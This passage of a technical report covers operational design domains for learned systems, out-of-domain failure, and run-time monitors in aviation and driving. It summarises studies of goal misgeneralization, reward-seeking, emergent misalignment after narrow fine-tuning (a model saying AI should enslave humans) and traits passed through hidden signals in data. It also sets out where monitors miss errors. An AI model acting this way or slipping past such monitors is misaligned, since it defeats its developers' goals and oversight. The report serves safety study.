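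The aviation experiment used two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, a planned collision-avoidance system. VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HCAS advises them to turn. Both have a known domain, so a computed boundary can be checked against it. For VCAS, the other aircraft must be within 3,000 feet vertically and at most 40 seconds from its closest approach. The domain also limits the aircraft's own climb rate and the previous advice. The recorded states supplied 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. The test used a million points for each system, half spread evenly over a slightly enlarged domain and half scattered near anchors.

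Precision, the share of accepted points that were in the domain, stayed above 0.99 at every threshold. Accepting every point would have given a precision of 0.79 for VCAS and 0.74 for HCAS. Recall, the share of in-domain points that the boundary accepted, was 0.63 for VCAS and 0.65 for HCAS at the loosest threshold. It fell to 0.59 for VCAS and 0.46 for HCAS at the threshold set for a 10% false-exclusion rate.

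At that threshold, the boundary rejected 41% of the in-domain points for VCAS and 54% for HCAS. This is consistent with the 10% limit, because the limit applies only to new records that resemble the old ones, and the recorded states did not cover large parts of the domain. Half the test points were placed near anchors, which probably raised recall. More records of the same kind would hardly have helped, since a VCAS boundary built from only 5,000 anchors had the same recall at the loosest threshold.

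The high precision is also less impressive than it sounds, because both known domains are boxes. The lowest and highest recorded values of each parameter would have reproduced them exactly, provided that the recordings reached the limits. In a harder second VCAS experiment, Christensen and colleagues declared one region out of domain, in which the aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They built boundaries from records outside that region and tested them on points inside it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points, and the kernel method 4.2%. When they also gave the kernel method the region's own records as out-of-domain examples, it wrongly accepted only 0.55%.

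That last improvement depended on someone knowing where the region was. The region contained 62,192 recorded states, a tenth of the total. Without the instruction to exclude them, the method would have used them as anchors and placed imminent collisions between two aircraft well inside the domain.

The kernel method's results also depend heavily on its settings. In a synthetic test with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain because many weak scores added up. Setting the threshold on held-out records largely fixed this, and the method then rejected at least 93.6% of outside points across three test shapes, including the five-dimensional one. The method also mishandles angles in HCAS, treating bearings of 179° and −179° as 358° apart, although an aircraft at either bearing is almost directly behind.

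The synthetic tests went up to twelve parameters. A camera image has millions of pixel values, so a developer of an end-to-end driving system would first have to reduce each image to a short list of features, and the boundary would apply only to those features.

### Missing parameters and wrong records

The kernel method requires a list of parameters chosen in advance. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) focus on that list in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, written as groundwork for the aviation standard that EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing. In their approach, engineers choose parameters for the environment, the operation and the health of the system, give them ranges and sometimes distributions, and then classify data by where they fall. The paper gives no formula for a boundary.

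One example is a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside it has a smaller domain that starts at sea level, because too few take-offs have been recorded below that. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the component is meant for them, their flights will appear as outliers even though they belong inside the domain. A boundary computed from recorded data would include those flights automatically, but only if the data contained cargo aircraft. It would also exclude the combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, which the specified ranges permit although no runway is that high.

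Other errors in Kaakai and colleagues' classification would remain whatever boundary was chosen. They use the term "inlier" for a wrong record that falls inside the domain, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 because of a scaling error. They use "novelty" for a condition that looks in-domain only because the engineers left out a parameter. For example, a given airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold. If the domain lists only Mach number and altitude, a model trained on cold-weather take-offs may receive ordinary inputs on a hot day and respond as if the air were cold.

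If the full condition is $(x, t)$, where $x$ contains the listed parameters and $t$ is the missing temperature, the kernel affinity depends only on $x$. It therefore gives $(x, t_1)$ and $(x, t_2)$ the same score, regardless of the kernel widths or the number of records. Kaakai and colleagues add that a run-time monitor may also miss such conditions.

Comparing a written domain with a computed one can still reveal mistakes in either. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes finding them by starting from the written domain. Engineers express it as a set of scenarios and assign each data point to the scenarios it illustrates. They then check that the data are complete and representative, as under EASA's guidance, and that each scenario has a minimum number of data points. For VCAS, this check should reveal the unvisited parts of the domain, and the developers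 could collect more data or narrow the domain. The proposal is part of a doctoral project, and Rabe has yet to test it on public driving datasets.

### Well covered by data, and safe

Christensen and colleagues state that their boundary shows where operational data are dense, and that determining which conditions are safe is a separate task. If a company's delivery vehicles have crossed a badly marked junction five thousand times and avoided accidents only by luck, the junction will have an affinity close to 1. A quiet street they have never used will be out of domain, even if it is safe.

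Developers can learn something about a model's accuracy on an input from the density of training data near it. Schultz and colleagues found, in data on the properties of materials, that predictions far from the training data generally had larger errors and less reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. To choose a cut-off, they count test points as in-domain if the model's error on them is acceptably small, then look for the density that best separates those points from the rest. Their main versions judge points in groups, because a model may get a single unfamiliar case right by luck. This method ties the boundary to performance, but it requires test data with known answers. Developers must also choose what counts as "in-domain". Schultz and colleagues try four definitions and say that none is uniquely correct.

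Neural networks for collision avoidance are unusually easy to check, because they are compressed copies of a table that gives the right advice for every state on a fine grid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) checked such networks against every entry in the tables for VCAS and HCAS. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, so up to 3% of the advice could still be wrong even though the data covered every point on the grid. A small additional table stores the right answer wherever the network fails, so the combined system always gives the intended advice on the grid. The check does not cover states between grid points.

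Perfect agreement with the table would not prove that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how they move after each piece of advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a model of the aircraft's motion, and verified that neither system could reach a near mid-air collision under their assumptions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied a stricter test to VCAS networks by requiring safety over unlimited time. They proved this for some scenarios, and in others they mapped every region where the network's advice was unsafe. Both analyses used the networks and the equations of flight, and neither considered the number of records near a state.

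## How learned systems behave outside their domain

A learned system can meet unfamiliar inputs inside its operating domain as well as outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain and a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have learned neither. The two cases are much alike for the model, so most of the experiments below change the data without referring to a stated domain.

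A learned system often answers correctly when given an unfamiliar input. It can also give a confident wrong answer, default to an answer close to the average of its training data, rely on a misleading clue, or skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

### Confident error

A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each possible answer $k$, then converts the scores into percentages. The usual conversion, called softmax, is

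$$\text{confidence}_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. With two possible answers, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in one common type of network this lead grows without limit. ReLU networks consist of units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers alone. The argument runs as follows:

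1. While the same units stay at zero, the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The possible patterns of zero and non-zero units divide the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves away in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one that it has left. It must eventually stay in one region for good.
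3. In that region, the score for answer $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The answer with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. Softmax converts this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

The proof fails only where two answers tie for the lead, which is very rare in a trained network.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks on four standard image collections and scaled up random noise images until each network was 99.9% confident in its classification of them. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other collections. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the proof does not cover them directly. Even when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into that range, the networks were more than 95% confident about at least 98.7%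 of the noise images.

The effect was weaker with more natural images. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 94.9% confidence on new pictures of them and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its categories.

Some classifiers avoid this overconfidence by design. If a classifier computes its scores from bell-shaped curves centered on the training points, as the kernel method in the previous section does, all its scores approach zero far from the data, so it assigns nearly equal confidence to every answer. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can also prevent this overconfidence in a ReLU network, because far from the data the extra class scores much higher than the original ones.

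Large language models have a different architecture, so the 2018 proof does not directly apply to them, but they do often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on elementary questions and used one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to label the failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not label correct answers in the same way, so these figures don't show whether an expression of doubt is a useful warning.

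### Drift towards an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a gentler pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant, roughly the best answer available to someone who could not see the input at all:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct training answers and $L$ is the penalty for error. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from ten classes, $c^*$ is a 10% probability for each class.

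Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights than signals from familiar ones, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constants account for most of the output. Kang and colleagues fed a signal of zero into the late layers of trained networks and found that the constants alone produced an output close to $c^*$.

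This is compatible with the proof about confident error because that proof requires inputs to grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs within a fixed size. The network that was 80% confident about house numbers had drifted a little toward the 10% confidence that full drift would have produced.

Kang and colleagues used the drift in a game with ten classes of image. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained a network to predict the points for each option. Naming any particular class earns on average $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points, so abstaining has the highest score in the network's average prediction. The network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier scored about as well on familiar images but almost never abstained.

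An average answer is therefore cautious only if the designers have made it so. Suppose a network in the delivery vehicle estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the average distance in its training data was 25 m. If something unfamiliar is 5 m ahead, the network's estimate may drift towards 25 m, and the vehicle will keep going.

Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight datasets but found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they cannot yet say when the drift is dependable. Their text experiments used DistilBERT, a small model by current standards. The failures that Kelly and colleagues recorded in large models don't look like drift. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong attempts, and 40% of the failed cases were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. But the questions were not especially strange,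 so this is weak evidence about what large models do far from their training data.

### Shortcuts that worked only in training

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the right answer, even if it has little to do with the question. The classifier described earlier, which recognised bears by the snow behind them, had learned a shortcut of this kind.

Shortcuts are a particular worry in medicine, where software often moves between hospitals. In a hypothetical example, one hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on each image. The mark appears on 90% of images from patients with pneumonia and on 10% of the others, so a model that relies only on the mark is right 90% of the time. A second hospital uses the portable machine for half the patients in each group, and there the model is right only half the time. Tests at the first hospital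 cannot reveal the problem, because the mark is linked to pneumonia in the test images too. The second hospital may still be well within the software's intended use.

The National Academies give a related reason why novelty detectors fail. A classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart, so it may represent a new kind of object as a familiar one.

Current language models still take shortcuts. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or given the standard answer to a well-known puzzle without noticing that a detail had been changed.

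### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places.

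The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall instead, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

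Scores alone can make this look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava on its way to the right.

Langosco and colleagues regard this as potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that loses its skills in an unfamiliar environment may have an accident, but one that keeps them can use them to bring about a bad result. They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels partly fixed the problem, as the agents then went for the coin far more often.

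It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, generally found that shape mattered more in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The agents chose consistently enough that a simple ranking predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held back from the analysis. Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, so a developer who knows only the last stage may predict the agent's behaviour wrongly.

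Training a language model on one kind of input can make it fail on another, even if it keeps the ability to succeed there. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model taught to alternate between two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, but the training had selected Alice, who refused. The researchers built the model to fail, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

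In ordinary language models, two goals may coincide throughout training, as the coin and the right-hand end did. For instance, a model may write good code because the user wants it or because it earns a high grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers train the model on documents stating that the grader prefers one thing and the user another, then see which preference it follows.

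### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a general model to one task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. This can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

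The flawed code was not enough to cause this, since the same examples had no comparable effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, present before fine-tuning, carries the broad effect. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not undergone this fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%.

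In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. They removed test questions about the training data's subject and, for 12 of the datasets, trained comparison models on the same prompts with harmless answers. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The highest and lowest scores are harder to interpret because Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score, and the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched.

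Short tests can miss the effect. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced the effect at a rate of zero on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but increased discriminatory answers by 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' scale. Betley and colleagues also got more harmful answers when they asked for replies in a code format, as in the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would produce misaligned answers afterwards, which may eventually help testers choose what to test.

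Developers also cannot rely on reading the fine-tuning examples to catch problems. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with known negative associations, such as 666. Evidence used to certify a model before fine-tuning therefore does not automatically apply afterwards, even for tasks the new examples did not cover.

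### Failures inside an easy domain

Kelly and colleagues' exam shows how uneven performance can be in a domain that looks simple. It has 136 families of four questions, 544 in total, and each family consists of a question and three close variants. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times.

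The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 answers in all. The average for the same five models was 86%.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it got right on only some tries. In one family of four questions about spatial arrangement, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

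These failures would be hard to exclude by redrawing the domain. Nobody could have identified that variant from a description of the task, since it tests the same skill as its neighbours. Human intuition is also a poor guide, because people did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones, while the models showed the opposite pattern. An expert who writes "simple visual questions" into an operating domain may be including the questions the model answers least reliably.

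The exam overstates everyday error rates because its writers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. It shows that such gaps exist but does not measure how often ordinary users would meet them.

### When models generalise well

A learned system can still answer correctly outside its domain. The best models answered almost all of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try, although the writers had composed them from scratch and chosen ones that other models found difficult. AI systems have also solved problems that no one had solved before, so the solutions could not have been in their training data. Kelly and colleagues' examples include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations of fluid flow, and the formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean, reported by L. Alpöge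 in November 2026.

Even small agents trained on modest variety can generalise far beyond it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth, and the agent then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

The risk of using a system outside its certified domain depends partly on how easily someone can check its output. A mathematician can run a new proof through a proof checker without having to trust the model that wrote it. A self-driving delivery vehicle has no equivalent way to confirm that the road ahead is clear, and a mistake may injure someone before anybody notices it.

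### What monitors and fallbacks have to handle

A run-time monitor that uses only the model's confidence may detect a classifier drifting towards an even spread of answers, but it will miss confident errors. To catch those, it needs separate information about the input or the surroundings. Designers can also make drift useful by giving the model a safe option, such as stopping, and training it to predict the value of each option. Without a safe option, a model that drifts towards an average answer may output "25 m to the nearest obstacle", which looks normal.

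When a model relies on a shortcut, its input and its confidence may both look normal. A hospital whose X-ray practice differs from that in the training data would therefore have to compare a sample of the model's answers with radiologists' diagnoses before relying on it, and again whenever the hospital changed its equipment. Fine-tuned models need similar retesting, including on subjects that the new training data did not cover.

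A monitor that watches for erratic behaviour would not flag the CoinRun agent, which runs and jumps as well as it did in training. To catch this kind of failure, a monitor has to check whether the agent achieved the intended result, or block certain actions regardless of the agent's goal. The fallback also needs the authority to overrule a controller that still appears to be working well.

Asking a language model the same question several times will expose answers that vary, but not errors it repeats every time. A second model of the same general kind, used as a check or a fallback, may well fail on the same input. In 83 of the 122 families in which at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the wrong answers.

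## Detecting at run time that a system has left its domain

A run-time monitor compares measurements with limits, so its designers have to decide what to measure. They can check the conditions listed in the domain's definition, how closely each input resembles the training data, the model's own uncertainty, or the system's output and behaviour. EASA's guidance calls for several of these checks at once. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes separate objectives for checking that inputs stay within the domain's ranges and distributions, that outputs stay within set limits, and that the model's confidence stays high enough.

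### What each kind of monitor misses

A monitor of the stated conditions checks readings such as the delivery vehicle's speed, position and local weather against the written limits. It cannot react to anything the specification omits. If a lorry throws mud over the camera on a dry street, the monitor keeps reporting that the vehicle is in its domain.

A likeness monitor scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data, so it would probably react to the mud. Some versions measure simple properties such as brightness. Others use a second network that is trained to compress and rebuild the training images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor will still accept a grey van against a grey wall if the training data contained such scenes, even if the model misreads the van.

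Dario and colleagues would limit this category to monitors that use only the input. An alarm based on the model's internal activity could mean that the image was strange or that the model misread an ordinary one. They put monitors of internal activity and outputs in a separate category, "out-of-model-scope" monitors, which are meant to predict errors. Some of these use the model's confidence. Others measure how far several separately trained networks disagree, or compare the model's internal activity with patterns recorded during correct answers. All of them can miss a confident error, because it may produce the same signals as a correct answer.

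Designers can also check whether the outputs make sense. If a detector reports a pedestrian in one frame, nobody in the next and the pedestrian again in the third, the second result is probably wrong. Another option is to check the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance its distance from the centre of the lane. This check catches failures whatever their cause, but often only after the vehicle has begun to drift. It also requires a trustworthy measurement of the vehicle's position, and many camera-based tasks have no good source of measurements other than the network itself.

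### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on the runway-detection task described earlier. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all inside the approach cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew its box too loosely.

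The monitors worked in series:

- The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone.
- The likeness monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of grey levels and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training set.
- The model-scope monitor used values from the detector's last internal layer. The researchers had recorded these values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and drawn a box around each group. The monitor rejected detections that fell outside the boxes.

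The first three columns of figures are percentages of all the test images. The last column follows from them by division.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Likeness | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
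| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the missed errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors amounting to 8.2% of the test set, only 1.5 percentage points less than the monitors caught. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

The domain monitor did little better than chance at finding errors, because the detector was nearly as accurate outside the approach cone as inside it. The monitor is still useful because it keeps the system within the conditions for which there is evidence. The model-scope monitor was the most selective of the three. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

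In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. The position readings stayed the same, so a domain monitor could not have reacted. The likeness monitor caught every error at the strongest levels of brightness, noise and one kind of blur, but only by rejecting every image. The model-scope monitor, which had performed best on clean images, did poorly. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The monitor relies on signals from the same network that the noise disrupts, so they recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first.

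### From a written domain to a monitor

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have automated much of the work of building a domain monitor. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, translate a written domain into RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data. One of their examples is a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. The procedure has five steps:

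1. Engineers build a tree of conditions in a graphical tool, following ISO 34503, and enter the limits. The drone must fly 20 to 50 m above the ground, at no more than 10 m/s, with pitch and roll within 10°.
2. The tool exports the tree as a structured text file. Each parameter has a lower and an upper bound and may also have warning bounds, here 25 m and 45 m for altitude.
3. A program converts each bound into a "trigger", a condition that raises an alarm whenever it is true.
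4. Engineers match each parameter by hand to a field in the drone's flight log.
5. An interpreter runs the triggers over recorded logs, or a compiler turns them into code that can run on board.

Most of the opportunities for error are in the fourth step. The domain gives altitude in metres above the ground, while the log gives it in millimetres above sea level. In the published example, the altitude triggers are at 200 m and 230 m, which fits a site about 180 m above sea level. If the ground rose by 20 m, a drone flying at 205 m above sea level would pass the check while only 5 m above the ground. For later flight tests, the engineers added a terrain map so that the monitor could calculate height above the ground.

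Some conditions, such as cloudiness or an urban setting, have no dedicated sensor, so engineers must define them from lower-level readings or outside data. If a required sensor is missing or fails, the monitor cannot establish that the system is in its domain. Torens, Gupta and colleagues say the learned component cannot then be used safely.

In 2025, Torens and colleagues reported 12 test flights, all but the first over mannequins standing in for people. The drone recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random 587 of them. Across all flights, 74% of the detector's reports were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. On images inside the domain, the figures were 96% and 87%. That is a large improvement, but some of the excluded flights were far outside the limits, at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether 50 m is the right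 upper limit.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and variety of grey levels stayed much the same. Only the edge measure showed the blur, so a likeness monitor without it would have missed the fault. That measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 on the flights within the domain.

### Learning a monitor from failures

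Engineers cannot write triggers without knowing which conditions cause a model to fail. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) faced this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline. They treated the network as a black box, with no information about its training images, and learned a monitor from 500 simulated runs.

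They first chose features the aircraft could measure without the camera, such as the time of day, cloud and rain. The safety requirement was that the aircraft get within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. They then cut each run into short windows and labelled each window by what happened afterwards, so that the monitor would learn to predict trouble while there was still time to act. A window counted as safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of ten time steps, starting five steps ahead.

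They trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in "alarm" or "no alarm", on the labelled windows. They adjusted the training to miss fewer dangers, accepting more false alarms.

The first monitor raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the TaxiNet network. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where long skid marks covered the centreline. More runs would not have helped, because the monitor received the same inputs whether or not there were skid marks. The researchers added skid marks as a feature, with a window of ten steps. The resulting second monitor switched to a safe controller on the marked stretch and back to TaxiNet after it. The simulator could supply the position of the skid marks, but a real aircraft would need a runway map or another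 sensor.

Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, make the search for such failures part of the learning. The general method starts with a candidate monitor and uses a simulator to look for counterexamples, which are runs where the monitor missed a coming failure or raised a false alarm. The learning program adds these to its data, produces a new candidate and repeats the search.

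Torfah and Seshia combine this with conformance testing, which checks how well a monitor's verdicts match the system's actual behaviour. About 18,400 independent runs are enough, by a standard statistical bound, to estimate the rate of disagreement to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The estimate holds only for the mix of conditions in the simulator.

Decision trees suit this work partly because people can read them, as Cluitmans points out in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*. For a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the model's uncertainty with measured rain, fog and light in a single confidence score, and refine the domain's limits with a tree learned from simulated runs. One branch covers fast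 driving in heavy rain. If its fog figure is visibility in metres, as in their list of limits, the branch permits visibility below about 2,600 m but forbids clearer air. An engineer reading the tree would want to know whether that rule reflects a real effect or too few simulated runs, but would be unlikely to notice such a rule inside a neural network.

### How often an alarm is right

The detection rate $d$ is the share of out-of-domain moments in which a monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of in-domain moments in which it does so. If a share $\pi$ of all moments is out of domain, the proportion of alarms that are right is

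$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose that 1 moment in 1,000 is out of domain, and that the monitor detects 95% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Of 100,000 moments, 100 are out of domain, and they produce 95 alarms. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.9% of all alarms are correct.

Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only to 2.0%, because the system is inside its domain far more often than outside it, and nearly all the alarms come from those in-domain moments. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. At ten readings a second, the original monitor would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Torfah and colleagues warn that people typically ignore monitors that raise many alarms.

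The runway experiment's results also look worse given how rare real problems are. The three monitors together caught 48% of the detector's errors and rejected 39% of its correct answers. About a quarter of their alarms were right, but only because the detector was wrong so often. If the detector made one error in 1,000 images and the monitors' two rates stayed the same, about 0.1% of the alarms would be right.

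### Combining readings and warning early

Designers can cut false alarms by waiting for several readings to agree. If the monitor above must flag three readings in a row before raising an alarm, and its mistakes are independent, its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.0125%, while its detection rate falls only to about 86%. About 87% of its alarms are then correct. At ten readings a second, waiting for the third reading delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 45 km/h covers 2.5 m.

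Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Spacing the readings a second apart makes them more independent, but the vehicle then travels 25 m between the first and the third, most of the 30 m it may be able to see ahead. Waiting for three readings also misses any exit from the domain that ends before the third.

A cumulative sum uses the strength of each reading as well as the number of alarms. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* applies one to a score $M_t$ that is large when the input at time $t$ looks unlike the training data. In its usual form, the running total is

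$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + M_t - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5, a single score of 4 raises the total to 3, and ordinary scores near zero soon bring it back down. Three successive scores of 3 raise it to 6 and trigger the alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay.

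Graded warnings give notice before the system reaches the limit. A drone descending at 2 m/s passes its 25 m warning bound two and a half seconds before it reaches the 20 m limit. In the German flight-test design, a light comes on when the monitor has rejected an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the past 30 seconds. The pilot can ignore a single rejected image and act on a run of them, but waiting for the count to rise takes time. Early warnings work only for quantities that change gradually, so they give no notice when, for example, mud covers a lens between one frame and the next.

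### Unusual inputs and harmful errors

In a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, researchers mix images like those the model was trained on with images from another collection, then score how well a detector separates the two. The score doesn't depend on whether the model classified the images correctly. Suppose a model is wrong on 45 of 900 familiar images and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images gets a perfect score. In use, it would stop 20 of the model's 65 errors, let through the other 45, and reject 80 correct answers.

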